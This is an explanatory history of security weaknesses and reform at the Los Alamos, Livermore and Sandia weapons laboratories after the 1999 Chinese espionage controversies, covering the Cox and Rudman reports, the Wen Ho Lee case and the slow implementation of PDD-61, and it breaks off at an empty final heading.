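# Security reform at US nuclear weapons laboratories after the 1990s espionage controversies

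## What are the weapons laboratories, and how did they guard secrets before 1999?

The United States designs and maintains its nuclear weapons at three government-owned laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. In 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs, and suspicion fell mainly on these laboratories. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns them, spent the following decade tightening their security. Auditors had been describing most of the security faults for years, and DOE had already tried twice in the 1990s to fix them.

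Los Alamos, founded in 1943 to build the first atomic bombs, and Livermore, founded in 1952 as its rival, design the nuclear explosive. Sandia engineers most of the rest of the weapon, including the electronics that arm and fire it. In 1998 Sandia had 7,500 contract employees, Los Alamos 6,900 and Livermore 6,400, according to DOE figures in *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. It is usually called the Rudman report, after former senator Warren Rudman, who chaired the panel. The report's facts deserve more trust than its angry tone and 90-day deadline might suggest, because much of its evidence came from older audits by DOE's own inspectors and by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

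For most of their history the laboratories checked new designs by exploding them, in later years underground in Nevada. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests before it stopped in September 1992, and it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. Without these tests, designers had to use computer simulations to judge whether a warhead would still work after ageing or alteration. The large programs they used, called weapons codes, calculate how the conventional explosive squeezes the nuclear material and how the chain reaction then develops. The laboratories had adjusted their codes over decades to match measurements from real tests, so anyone who obtained a code also obtained some of what those tests had taught. Because codes are computer files, someone could copy one and leave the original in place, making the theft harder to notice. The Rudman panel judged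 that the laboratories' high-performance computing was "particularly high on the espionage hit list" of other nations.

### Owned by the government, run by contractors

DOE owns the sites, the equipment and the weapons information, but a university or company, called the operating contractor, runs each laboratory, hires its scientists and other staff, and receives its costs plus a fee. The University of California had run Los Alamos and Livermore since their founding, and a subsidiary of Lockheed Martin ran Sandia. The model dates from the Second World War, when the Army's engineers and the University of California built the bomb together. Its main advantage is recruitment, since a contractor can offer scientists conditions closer to those in universities or industry than the civil service can. The Rudman panel wanted to keep the model despite its criticism.

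The drawback is that DOE officials have no direct authority over a careless physicist. They have to work through the contractor, and in the 1990s they had little leverage over it. A 1998 government assessment, which the panel quoted, concluded that short of cancelling the whole contract, DOE lacked adequate penalties and rewards to ensure good day-to-day security.

Several layers of federal staff also stood between the Energy Secretary and a laboratory. The Rudman panel set out the numbers for Sandia:

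| Level | Sandia's case | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| DOE headquarters, under the Energy Secretary | Several programme offices, chiefly Defense Programs | 5,000 |
| Field office | Albuquerque, which also oversaw Los Alamos | 1,300 |
| Area office | Kirtland Air Force Base | 55 |
| Laboratory | Sandia and its operating contractor | 7,500 contract employees |

Orders were supposed to pass from the Secretary through a programme office, the field and area offices, and the contractor to the laboratory's own managers, but in practice they came from many directions. Until Energy Secretary Bill Richardson reorganised the department in spring 1999, Sandia answered to nine DOE security organisations. Senior DOE officials usually answered "It depends" when the panel asked whom they reported to.

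The panel's preferred comparison was the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys and helps run the country's spy satellites and needed no more than 15 contracting officers for even its largest contracts. A satellite contract is simpler to oversee than a laboratory with thousands of researchers, as the panel partly conceded, but that hardly explains such a large gap.

Those offices did not produce clear rules. A report to the Energy Secretary in January 1994 warned that no single headquarters office was responsible for security, and that several programme offices had built up their own security staffs, which issued duplicate guidance. A member of the U.S. House of Representatives made a similar complaint at a 1999 hearing, saying that DOE had nearly 20 security contractors and subcontractors around the country and had not given them effective policy guidance. The problem is older than DOE,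 which Congress created in 1977 by merging more than 40 agencies and organisations. In 1949 the departing security director of its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, complained that delegation to the field offices had left him with little more than a staff job.

### The rules of secrecy

The Atomic Energy Act puts nuclear weapons information in a legal category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it, while most other government secrets become secret only when an official decides to classify them.

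To work with weapons information, a person needs a Q clearance, which DOE grants after a background investigation. The holder must also have a need-to-know for each document or file, meaning that their current work requires it. A Livermore chemist with a Q clearance, for example, has no right in principle to browse the drawings of a Los Alamos warhead. Need-to-know limits how much any one insider can betray, but it depends on people who are willing to refuse a colleague or on computer systems that block access.

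Computers led to another rule, that classified and unclassified networks must be kept separate. Weapons codes and design data belong on machines with no connection to the internet, and ordinary machines handle email, administration and open research. Many employees use both networks, so one of them could break the separation by moving a secret file to the unclassified network, by mistake or on purpose.

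These rules are all part of security, which DOE treated as a separate job from counterintelligence. In *FY1992 Budget Request*, his testimony to Congress, William Barker (1991), DOE's acting head of security affairs, said the security programmes were meant to prevent the theft of weapons or nuclear material, the sabotage of facilities and the compromise of classified information. Guards, locks, clearances and document registers serve that purpose against any adversary, whereas counterintelligence focuses on foreign intelligence services. Its officers try to learn what a service wants and whom it is approaching, brief scientists before trips abroad and question them afterwards, and pass suspicious cases to the FBI. The difference matters because physical safeguards cannot stop a physicist with every necessary clearance from accidentally revealing something over dinner at a conference in Beijing.

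### Strong fences, weak control of people and files

The laboratories were good at keeping strangers out. Members of the Rudman panel were impressed by the barbed wire, sensors, cameras and armed guards, and they found only a few cases in the laboratories' history in which an outsider could have broken in by force. Some security measures exceeded what any threat required. DOE's inspector general found in 1996 that Los Alamos held more than four weapons for every armed officer, counting those off duty. When Energy Secretary Federico Peña announced new measures in November 1997, the press release, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Security at US Nuclear Facilities* (1997), began with new technologies, outside experts and a role for Navy SEALs in training for mock attacks.

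Control of the people already inside was much looser. Inspectors reported in 1990 and 1991 that one weapons laboratory had obtained Q clearances for more than 2,000 employees who had no need to see classified information. According to a 1992 report to the Secretary, the three main defence laboratories had a policy of clearing everyone, whatever their job. Some people held clearances only to shorten the walk from the car park. A new employee waited more than a year on average for a first clearance, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported, and the retired general who led a DOE review compared the life of highly trained recruits in the meantime to a "leper colony". The delay gave managers good reason to request clearances early and for everybody. Many people therefore held clearances, and for most of them need-to-know was the only remaining barrier to secrets unrelated to their work.

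The laboratories controlled paper records poorly. In DOE's early years, investigators found documents detailing the most advanced weapon designs on publicly accessible library shelves at Los Alamos. GAO reported in 1991 that Livermore could not account for some 10,000 classified documents. Most were probably misfiled or destroyed without a record, but a laboratory that routinely loses track of thousands of documents is unlikely to notice when one is stolen.

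Computers were the most serious weakness, because one person could move in minutes as many documents as would once have filled a van. In 1986 DOE inspectors warned that users at one weapons laboratory could remove the classification from a file and move it from the secure part of the computer system to the open part undetected. In 1988, 1992, 1994 and 1998, GAO criticised how one laboratory separated its classified and unclassified networks. GAO's 1991 review of DOE's own inspections counted more than 220 computer security weaknesses at 16 facilities.

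DOE had rules against much of this. Edward McCallum, who had directed its Office of Safeguards and Security, told a House subcommittee in October 1999 that policy already required encryption and firewalls but laboratories frequently ignored it. He had been pressing for better computer security since 1995, according to Nextgov's *Computer security at center of DOE problems, top officials say* (1999). Several laboratories, and the Washington officials who funded them, had resisted, arguing that even firewalls and passwords were too expensive and "a hindrance to science".

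### What the government spent

DOE's spending on security fell by roughly a third over the decade before 1999, according to the Rudman panel, but from an unusually high level. After a 1983 report on the danger of terrorism, DOE had roughly doubled its security budget in five years, mostly to pay for guards, fortified towers, helicopters and alarms. If both figures are in comparable dollars, which the panel does not make clear, the budget was still higher after the cut than in the early 1980s.

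The guard force still shrank. *Testimony of Edward J. McCallum* puts the protective force across all DOE sites at 5,640 in 1992 and about 3,500 in 1999, while the stock of nuclear material it protected grew by more than 30%. McCallum had already told Congress in June 1999 that shrinking resources and low priority had left DOE's protection "not effective". He was defending a programme he had run and had an interest in describing it as underfunded, so his assessment is easier to dismiss than his head counts.

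DOE had never budgeted much for counterintelligence. In fiscal 1997 it set aside $3.7 million and spent only $2.3 million. That spending was less than a third of one per cent of the yearly allocation for securing nuclear weapons work, which the Rudman panel put at more than $800 million in 1999. Some counterintelligence officers were part-timers with little experience, and their work was often limited to basic awareness briefings and occasional conversations with returning travellers, even as foreign visits to the laboratories were rising. The FBI lent DOE an agent in 1988 to help build a proper programme, but he could not get access to senior officials. In 1994 the FBI recalled two more agents because headquarters had no control over the programme.

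Edward Curran, an FBI executive, took charge of DOE counterintelligence in April 1998. That November he told the Cox Committee that the department had no counterintelligence programme, "nor has there been one at DOE for many, many years", according to a statement in the Senate Intelligence Committee's hearing record.

Lack of money explains the thinner guard force and the weak counterintelligence effort, but not the other failures. Withdrawing an unneeded clearance costs almost nothing, and auditors found delays of 11 to 51 months in fixing faults, some as minor as a broken doorknob.

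### The reforms of 1990 and 1996

Energy Secretary James Watkins, a retired admiral, made the first serious attempt to fix DOE's security. In April 1989, soon after taking office, he ordered a department-wide review, and a task force under James Freeze, a retired Army major general, reported in December 1990. The task force made 300 recommendations but found no "bleeding wounds" that endangered national security, the Los Angeles Times reported. It judged that physical protection had improved but that the accounting for classified documents was still unsatisfactory.

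On the day he released the report, Watkins ordered the Office of Safeguards and Security moved out of Defense Programs, the part of DOE that ran weapons work. Until then, the officials who set security rules had reported to the same chief as the people whose work those rules slowed. The task force also wanted security to have its own line in the budget, so that managers could not quietly spend the money elsewhere. In March 1991 Barker told Congress that the transfer was under way, that DOE had nearly finished an inventory of its secret documents, and that it was redefining its categories of classified information to reduce the number of Q clearances. The budget line was still under review.

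Watkins left in January 1993 with the rest of the first Bush administration. His successor, Hazel O'Leary, made openness her priority, launched a major declassification effort and ended some of his security programmes. The Rudman panel concluded that his initiatives "all but evaporated". It did not review the 300 recommendations individually, and some of the work, such as the document inventory, was nearly complete before he left. But the panel's conclusion is well supported on the central point, since Watkins had wanted one strong security office and the report of January 1994 described several competing ones.

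Charles Curtis, O'Leary's deputy, tried again on a smaller scale. In November 1996 he called in the laboratory directors and field office heads and gave them six initiatives to strengthen counterintelligence and the control of foreign visitors. He also told the laboratories to assess the threats they faced. After Curtis left DOE in 1997, the department ignored most of the initiatives, even though Clinton was still president and only DOE's leadership had changed.

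DOE's leadership changed often. The department had nine Secretaries in its first 22 years, and its deputy secretaries stayed less than two years on average, while laboratory managers and career officials often stayed for decades. The Rudman panel accused DOE and laboratory bureaucrats of defeating reform by "waiting them out". They may not have needed a deliberate strategy, because Watkins and Curtis had acted largely through their own instructions, which could lapse without opposition once the two men left. In September 1997 an interagency counterintelligence board reviewed at least ten years of studies of DOE's security and found that the department had carried out few of their recommendations.

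## What did investigators say China had obtained, and how much of it stands?

In 1999 members of Congress and journalists often treated three claims as one: China had obtained secrets about American warheads, the secrets had come from a weapons laboratory, and the laboratories protected their secrets badly. Years of audits had established that security was weak. Intelligence agencies had good evidence that Chinese spies had obtained some secret warhead information, though less than the Cox Committee implied. But investigators never established that a laboratory was the source of the W88 warhead leak that led to the scandal.

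### The walk-in document

Los Alamos designed the W88, a small, tapered thermonuclear warhead, for the Trident II submarine-launched missile. China had reason to want a similar warhead. Its long-range force was about 20 large missiles in silos and caves, which an enemy might destroy in a first strike. Missiles on trucks or submarines would be harder to find but need lighter warheads. China conducted a series of nuclear tests from 1992 to 1996, apparently of such warheads, and some American analysts suspected that it had used stolen US designs.

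In 1995 a "walk-in", a stranger who volunteers information to an intelligence service, gave the CIA secret Chinese documents outside China. One of them, dated 1988, described several US warheads. According to Joseph Cirincione's *Cox Report and the Threat from China* (1999), most of its figures, such as yield and weight, were already easy to find, but the radius of the W88's primary was not. The primary is the fission bomb that sets off the rest of a thermonuclear warhead, and its size helps determine how small the whole warhead can be. Cirincione, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, was a harsh critic of the Cox Committee, so his account may understate how much the document revealed. The number of warheads it covered is also unclear. The committee counted six in its chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (House Select Committee, 1999), while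 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board counted seven.

The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in, which raised the question of why China would reveal its own spying. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, updated in 2006, lists the theories. China may have wanted to build up the walk-in as a double agent, make its nuclear deterrent look stronger, set off a disruptive spy hunt, or cast suspicion on Chinese students in America so that they would come home. It may simply have made a mistake. Other theories were that the walk-in sold the papers for personal gain, or that a rival of China planted them in Taiwan.

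These doubts weaken the document as evidence less than they first seem to. Analysts who knew its history still concluded that it contained US design information, and unless a third country planted it, China must have had whatever secrets were in it. The motive matters more for working out where the secrets came from, because an intelligence service that chooses which papers to reveal can also protect its best source. The document gave little indication of the source anyway. The Rudman panel found that key W88 data had been available to many military and government bodies since at least 1983, and the leak could have come from any of them.

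### A committee formed to study satellites

The House set up the Cox Committee on 18 June 1998, originally to find out whether help from two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, had improved China's missiles. The companies had launched satellites on Chinese rockets and, after several launches failed, had helped to work out why. The committee had five Republican members, four Democrats and about six months to do its work.

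According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, the committee turned to nuclear secrets only after 15 October, when former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld alerted it to a problem. It took testimony on the subject on two days, 12 November and 16 December, and approved its report unanimously on 30 December. Cirincione counted three witnesses: the DOE intelligence official Notra Trulock, a CIA analyst and a Los Alamos employee. The Congressional Research Service lists the FBI among the agencies that testified, so there may have been a fourth.

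In the public version of its report, released on 25 May 1999, the committee wrote that China had stolen classified information on seven US warheads, including every warhead then deployed on American intercontinental missiles, and had acquired design information "on a par with our own". It judged that the thefts had saved China years of work and that the laboratories "almost certainly remain penetrated". The committee reasoned partly from the number of nuclear tests. China had carried out 45, compared with about 1,030 by the United States, and the committee considered 45 too few for China to have developed advanced warheads unaided. But it admitted that the effect of the thefts was hard to judge "because so much is unknown".

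Chinese weapons scientists gave a different explanation to Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had taken part in exchanges with them. They said they had started work on small warheads in the 1970s but, lacking supercomputers, had not succeeded until a test in September 1992. They had an interest in denying theft, but their account shows that the number of tests alone cannot establish whether theft occurred.

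The Cox Committee's (1999) recommendations about the laboratories were mostly requests for further study. It asked the president to report every six months on the response to Chinese espionage, and the inspectors general of five departments and agencies to examine the risks of scientific exchanges with China. It called on DOE to urgently build an effective counterintelligence programme, which a presidential order of February 1998, PDD-61, already required. It asked Congress to check progress on that order and to consider whether DOE was fit to keep the nuclear weapons work. It also requested a comprehensive damage assessment, which soon became the best available check on the committee's own findings.

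### What the intelligence agencies concluded

Robert Walpole, the senior intelligence officer for nuclear programmes, led the assessment. His team came from the CIA, the FBI, DOE, the Defense Department and other agencies, and included weapons experts from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. US intelligence agencies released the unclassified findings in April 1999, a month before the Cox report became public.

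| Question | House Select Committee | Intelligence Community |
|---|---|---|
| What did spying yield? | Classified information on seven warheads and on the neutron bomb | At least basic design information on several modern reentry vehicles, including the W88's, and features of the neutron bomb |
| Did China get blueprints? | It may have | Unknown |
| How much did the secrets help? | They saved years and gave China design information "on a par with our own" | They "probably accelerated" work on future weapons, but nobody can separate their effect from that of open sources and China's own research |
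| Would China copy US warheads? | It would use elements of US designs; an exact W88 copy would be very hard | It would more likely use the information in its own designs |
| Had its deployed forces changed? | Not yet; a new mobile missile could enter service by 2002 | No apparent modernisation so far |
| Did spying continue? | Almost certainly, and inside the laboratories | Almost certainly, against nuclear and non-nuclear targets |

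(A reentry vehicle is the hardened shell that protects a warhead on its way down, and a neutron bomb is a warhead that kills mainly by radiation.)

The committee and the agencies agreed that espionage had taken place, that it had yielded information about the W88 warhead, and that it had probably helped China. They disagreed about how much China had obtained. After briefing Congress, a senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1999), "We can't determine how much they got".

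Some people in Washington suspected that the administration would play down the damage to protect its China policy, so retired Admiral David Jeremiah led an independent review. According to the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), his panel agreed with the assessment and warned that each loss mattered more as US research shrank. The United States had long been able to tolerate some leaks because its research kept it ahead of countries that copied it. The panel also wanted the government to weigh the value of contacts with Chinese weapons scientists, on subjects such as safety and proliferation, before cutting them back.

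The Rudman panel also endorsed the assessment in June. It rejected both the view that China had acquired very little and the view that China had nearly duplicated the W88.

### The committee's critics

John Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee, had voted for the report but criticized it in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*. He argued that investigators could be sure of the loss of design data for only two warheads, the W88, which has several thousand parts, and the much older W70, a neutron weapon. For four others, China had obtained classified facts, such as the ratio of weight to explosive yield, but no designs. Readers of the report could easily miss this difference. Spratt also thought it absurd to put China on a par with the United States, which had built more than 30,000 nuclear weapons.

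Spratt blamed the committee's haste. It had not called veterans of the laboratories such as Harold Agnew, who directed Los Alamos when it developed the W88, or John Foster, who later sat on Jeremiah's panel. It also made at least one error, writing that the United States had never deployed a neutron weapon when it had deployed three types. Spratt still agreed with every other member that laboratory security was inadequate.

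Cirincione went further, calling the report a "propaganda piece" and arguing that the intelligence agencies had directly contradicted its main message. The agencies did contradict the report's claim of "on a par with our own", but not its finding that espionage had helped China. He stressed that the stolen information had not changed China's deployed missiles, but the agencies also considered its future missiles and thought the information had made an important contribution to those.

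In December 1999 Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation published a critique of the committee's report by four scholars, edited by Michael May, a former director of Livermore. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of the four, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, called the allegations of nuclear theft "largely unsupported" and wrote that nobody could tell how much of a future Chinese warhead would come from espionage, published research or China's own work. Nicholas Rostow, who had been the committee's deputy staff director, replied that the report was factually accurate and that almost all its important findings rested on classified evidence. Outsiders could not check that defence, but Spratt had seen the classified evidence and still objected, and the agencies, with more evidence and more time, made narrower claims.

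### Which secrets came from a laboratory?

The committee also relied on older cases. It wrote that China stole W70 design information from Livermore in the late 1970s and tested a neutron bomb in 1988. The FBI investigated a Livermore scientist, whom the press identified in 2000 as Gwo-Bao Min. He lost his job, but prosecutors lacked the evidence to charge him. Many officials believed that Livermore was the source, but no court ruled on the claim.

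Peter Lee's case is firmer, because he confessed. In 1985, while a researcher at Los Alamos, he explained to Chinese weapons scientists how to use lasers to produce tiny fusion explosions, which can help designers study weapons without full nuclear tests. In 1997, while working for the contractor TRW, he lectured in Beijing on detecting submarines by radar, using research that Livermore had developed. He pleaded guilty in December 1997 to passing on the laser information and to making a false statement. The court fined him $20,000 and ordered him to spend a year in a halfway house and do 3,000 hours of community service. The government did not prosecute him for the submarine lecture, because the military did not want the subject discussed in court. The laser information was classified when he disclosed it, though DOE declassified it in 1993, and it had nothing to do with the W88.

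The evidence was weakest for a supposed second theft of neutron bomb data in the 1990s, which the committee attributed to a weapons laboratory. According to Spratt, the allegation rested on a single piece of intelligence of unknown reliability, and the Congressional Research Service reported that the government had no evidence that any laboratory was involved.

### The case against Wen Ho Lee

The search for the source of the W88 leak began inside DOE. In 1995 the department asked a group of weapons designers and intelligence analysts to study the evidence, and they found only a limited loss of classified data. DOE officials did not pass this conclusion on to the FBI and overstated what the group had established. A DOE investigator, with help from an FBI agent on loan, began looking for a suspect. DOE compared the names of people who had worked on the W88 with records of travel to China and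 contact with Chinese scientists. It left out the armed forces and their contractors because it had no authority to investigate them, and it did not give the FBI a list of places outside DOE that held the same information.

In May 1996 DOE sent the FBI a report that named Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born physicist who wrote weapons codes at Los Alamos, and his wife Sylvia as the most likely suspects. Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, later reviewed the case for the Attorney General. In the Department of Justice's *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, he wrote that the inquiry should have produced several suspects but produced only the Lees. He found no evidence of racial bias, but the accusation persisted, as did worry in Congress about the case's effect on Asian American scientists. Bellows also thought that Lee deserved investigation. In 1982 the FBI had intercepted a call from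 Lee to Min, although Lee passed a polygraph test two years later and helped the FBI with the Min case. In December 1998 Lee admitted that two Chinese weapons scientists had visited his hotel room in Beijing in 1988 and asked about warhead design. He said he had not answered them, but he had left the incident out of his trip report.

The FBI then followed its only lead very slowly. One or two agents worked on the case in 1996, and for a long time it was the least urgent counterintelligence case in the Albuquerque office. In August 1997 Justice Department lawyers rejected a request for electronic surveillance, partly because the FBI had not ruled out other suspects. That month FBI Director Louis Freeh told DOE it did not have to leave Lee in place for the investigation, but DOE did not remove his access to weapons secrets until December 1998.

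Nobody looked at Lee's computer files either, although he had signed a waiver in April 1995 allowing Los Alamos to audit his computer use. A counterintelligence official searched the laboratory's records but missed the waiver, and the FBI learned of it only in May 1999. Bellows wrote in the Department of Justice's *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments* that a search in 1996 could have uncovered Lee's earlier copying and prevented him from making his last tape. Prosecutors later alleged that in 1993 and 1994 Lee had moved weapons codes and data from the classified network to an open one and then onto nine portable tapes. In 1997, while under full investigation, he copied current design codes onto a tenth.

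By early 1999 the FBI's Albuquerque office doubted that Lee was the source of the W88 leak, partly because examiners for DOE had told him in December that he had passed a polygraph test. The FBI later judged that he had failed, and Bellows agreed that the examiners had misread their charts, but prosecutors conceded in court that Lee had passed. The FBI said he failed another test in February. Agents interviewed him on 5 March, and he let them search his office, where they found the copied files. Two days later agents tried to get him to confess by threatening him with arrest and mentioning electrocution. Los Alamos dismissed him on 8 March, and newspapers soon named him.

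In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information. Some counts carried a possible life sentence, but none was for passing secrets to a foreign government. Seven of the ten tapes were missing, and the court refused him bail. He spent nine months in solitary confinement, part of that time in shackles.

The prosecution's case weakened as the trial approached. Lee said he had made the tapes as backups in case the laboratory changed its computer system again. When he copied the files, they carried a provisional label, "Protect As Restricted Data", and the government gave them a higher classification only after dismissing him. In August 2000 the weapons expert John Richter testified that 99% of the information was already public and that the real "crown jewels" were the data from nuclear tests. An FBI agent admitted he had wrongly told the court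 that Lee had lied to a colleague.

On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served and apologised for the unfair way the government had held him. The judge said senior officials had "embarrassed our entire nation and each of us who is a citizen of it". Lee told investigators that he had thrown the missing tapes away. FBI agents dug through a New Mexico landfill that autumn and reportedly found none.

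Richter may have been too relaxed about the files, since Spratt called the same codes a "mother-lode" of data and said their loss, if it had happened, was alarming. Even Lee acknowledged that he broke security rules by making the tapes outside the secure area and leaving files on the open network. It was worrying for the laboratories that an employee could copy weapons codes over several years without anyone noticing, and this was a security failure whether or not a foreign government ever saw a tape.

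Official reviews blamed nearly everyone involved. In August 1999 leaders of the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee from both parties faulted DOE, the FBI and the Justice Department. Bellows's report of nearly 800 pages, delivered to the Justice Department in May 2000, found that DOE's misrepresentations had led the FBI to investigate the "wrong" crime for years. In *Statement of Assistant Director John E. Collingwood*, the FBI spokesman replied that the bureau's persistence had led to the indictment, though the indictment depended on files that agents could have found years earlier. The bureau later said it had worked through all of the review's more than 40 recommendations, according to Fox News' *Justice Department Releases Report on Wen Ho Lee Probe*. In June 2006 the government and five news organisations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle a suit over leaks that had portrayed him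 as a spy.

### The search moves to the Pentagon

The FBI began to widen its search in April 1999, a month after Lee's dismissal. In June the Rudman panel explained that this was necessary because investigators had looked at only one of seven warheads, only at bomb designers, and only at a four-year period. In September Attorney General Janet Reno and Freeh announced that agents would also examine military sites and defence contractors. By then about 40 agents were working on the case.

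The walk-in document gave investigators another reason to look beyond the Los Alamos designers. The Congressional Research Service reported that by November 1999 the FBI had traced errors in the document's description of the W88 to one of the organisations that put the weapon together. The candidates included the Navy, Lockheed Martin and Sandia, which is itself a weapons laboratory, so the new evidence did not clear the laboratories altogether.

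In October 2000 the investigation shifted towards the Defense Department. Translators had been working through 13,000 pages of secret Chinese documents, and intelligence agencies concluded that China had acquired more classified information about missiles, including their heat shields, than about nuclear warheads. The Pentagon decided to hire 450 counterintelligence specialists. In May 2001 Richard Shelby, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, still had no doubt that China had spied on the nuclear weapons programme, but he said it remained unknown "how, and from whom, the Chinese got this information".

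## Why did a presidential order take a year to reach the laboratories?

On 11 February 1998, while the FBI was still investigating Wen Ho Lee, President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 61 (PDD-61), which ordered DOE to rebuild its counterintelligence programme. DOE did not send the laboratories its implementation plan until 4 March 1999, 386 days later and four days before Los Alamos dismissed Lee. A change of Energy Secretary explains about seven weeks of the delay. The rest came from the search for a new director, a study the order required, and slow work at DOE headquarters, where some officials opposed parts of the order.

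### From briefing to signature

In April 1997, less than a month after Federico Peña became energy secretary, FBI Director Louis Freeh gave him a highly critical report on DOE's counterintelligence. By July, Freeh and the CIA director were complaining that the department had not acted on it. Late that month, DOE officials briefed Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, on suspected Chinese espionage. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was not convinced that an earlier briefing, in April 1996, had given Berger enough grounds for a presidential order, but it thought the 1997 briefing clearly had.

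Berger asked the National Counterintelligence Policy Board, a committee of senior officials from the FBI, the CIA and other agencies, to review DOE's programme. The board, which found that DOE had ignored most of a decade's advice, made 25 recommendations on 2 September and proposed that the president impose them. On 15 October Freeh and the CIA director met Peña and his deputy, and all four agreed to prepare a directive. Officials involved feared that "if the Secretary spoke, the bureaucracy wouldn't listen", but thought it might listen to the president.

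Drafting the directive took all winter. DOE had placed counterintelligence under its Office of Intelligence in February 1995, and the draft had the two report separately to the Secretary. Officials fought over that change and over who would command the counterintelligence officers at the laboratories. The panel attributed much of the resistance to people protecting authority they had won in earlier disputes. An index of withheld papers at the Clinton Library lists a memo to Berger about the directive dated 5 February 1998, so White House staff were still working on it six days before Clinton signed.

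The panel considered this a normal amount of time for a presidential directive but too long for a matter so serious. It also doubted that the directive would have been signed at all without the policy board, which had existed only since 1994.

### What the order required

The full text was classified, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *Presidential Decision Directive No. 61* summarises the main provisions:

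- DOE had to separate intelligence and counterintelligence into two independent offices, both reporting to the Secretary.
- A senior FBI executive would run the counterintelligence office, with direct access to the Secretary and to the heads of the CIA and FBI.
- Laboratory directors would answer to the Secretary for counterintelligence at their sites, and DOE would add counterintelligence goals and performance measures to the laboratories' contracts.
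- Counterintelligence officers at the laboratories would have direct access to the laboratory director and would also report to the new office. DOE's field offices would lose their oversight role.
- The new office would inspect the programme every year, and another headquarters office would oversee foreign visits.
- The new counterintelligence director had to deliver a study 90 days after arriving. The Secretary had 120 days to tell Berger what DOE had done.

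Most of these provisions put fewer steps between the Secretary and a laboratory, and the contract clause used the government's main leverage over an operating contractor. DOE merged the two separated offices again in 2006, arguing that a single office would be more effective, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008).

The Secretary's report was due 120 days after the order was signed, on 11 June 1998, almost three weeks before the new director's study was due. DOE could have met the Secretary's deadline only by reporting without the study.

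### From signature to the laboratories

| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 1998 | Clinton signs PDD-61 | – |
| 1 April 1998 | Edward Curran of the FBI takes charge of counterintelligence | 49 |
| 1 July 1998 | Curran delivers his study | 91 |
| 13 November 1998 | Energy Secretary Bill Richardson sends Berger an action plan | 135 |
| 3 February 1999 | Richardson receives a detailed implementation plan | 82 |
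| 4 March 1999 | DOE issues the plan to the laboratories | 29 |

Curran delivered his study on time. His team visited eight DOE operations offices and nine national laboratories in under six weeks and made 46 recommendations. In testimony printed in the House Commerce Committee's *The State of Security at the Department of Energy's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000), he recalled finding only seven full-time counterintelligence staff at headquarters and a few untrained officers in the field, in a department that had more than 110,000 people with clearances.

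Peña resigned the day before the study arrived. The acting Secretary began reviewing it, and Richardson took office on 18 August. Richardson sent Berger an action plan 87 days later, accepting nearly all of Curran's recommendations. The Rudman panel allowed for the change of Secretary but still found the total wait of more than four months "unacceptable".

The action plan gave Curran's office 45 days to write the implementation plan, which had to name an office responsible for each recommendation. Writing it took 82 days, and another month passed before the laboratories received the plan.

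Officials kept arguing about the programme after Clinton had ordered it. Some wanted it to cover only the weapons laboratories, not DOE's other laboratories. Others objected to polygraph tests, which DOE accepted only after Berger and the CIA director intervened in person. Some officials refused to help at all, saying, "It won't work." The White House budget office repeatedly resisted requests for money, and the panel heard that the office's staff had lectured other officials on the "unimportance" of counterintelligence at DOE. The panel gave no dates for these disputes, so it is impossible to say how much delay each one caused.

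Some reforms began during the 386 days. Freeh and the CIA director explained the order to the laboratory directors in March 1998, and Curran testified that his office put many of the recommendations into practice while it was still writing the plan. In November 1998 Richardson gave Curran control of the laboratories' counterintelligence money and the sole right to nominate their counterintelligence officers.

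Curran had wanted federal employees to run counterintelligence at each laboratory so that they would answer more directly to headquarters. The laboratories persuaded him that staff would more readily accept a fellow contractor employee, according to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Redmond Panel* (2000), a review led by former CIA counterintelligence chief Paul Redmond.

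### Richardson's measures in 1999

Richardson moved much faster once the Lee case became public in March 1999. On 17 March he announced $8 million for computer security. On 6 April DOE shut down all classified computers at the three weapons laboratories for a security review, and they stayed off for weeks. Several DOE officials fought over who would give final approval to switch them back on.

On 11 May Richardson announced a much larger set of changes, which the Department of Energy's *Richardson Unveils Security Reform Package* (1999) called the most sweeping security reform in the department's history. A new Office of Security and Emergency Operations, under a "security czar", would take over security policy, computer security and emergency response from the programme offices. It would have a single security budget, separate from programme money. In 1990 Watkins's task force had asked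 for a separate budget line.

A second new office, for independent oversight, would inspect the laboratories and report directly to the Secretary. Its inspectors would arrive unannounced and try to break into laboratory networks using hackers' methods.

Richardson also asked Congress for an extra $50 million over two years for computer security. The money would pay for continual monitoring, random audits of individual users, and controls on disks, drives and other devices that could carry files away. Every computer would display a login banner warning users that officials might search it. The banner addressed a weakness in the Lee case, in which investigators had failed to find his signed consent to a search. Other measures included immediate suspension for serious breaches, security training for 1,000 computer administrators by the end of the year, and mandatory reporting of substantive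 contacts with people from sensitive countries.

Eugene Habiger, a retired Air Force general, became the security czar in June. He told the House Commerce Committee's investigators in October that Congress had not yet funded the department's full request for fiscal 2000, leaving him without the resources to carry out his mandate.

### The Rudman panel's verdict

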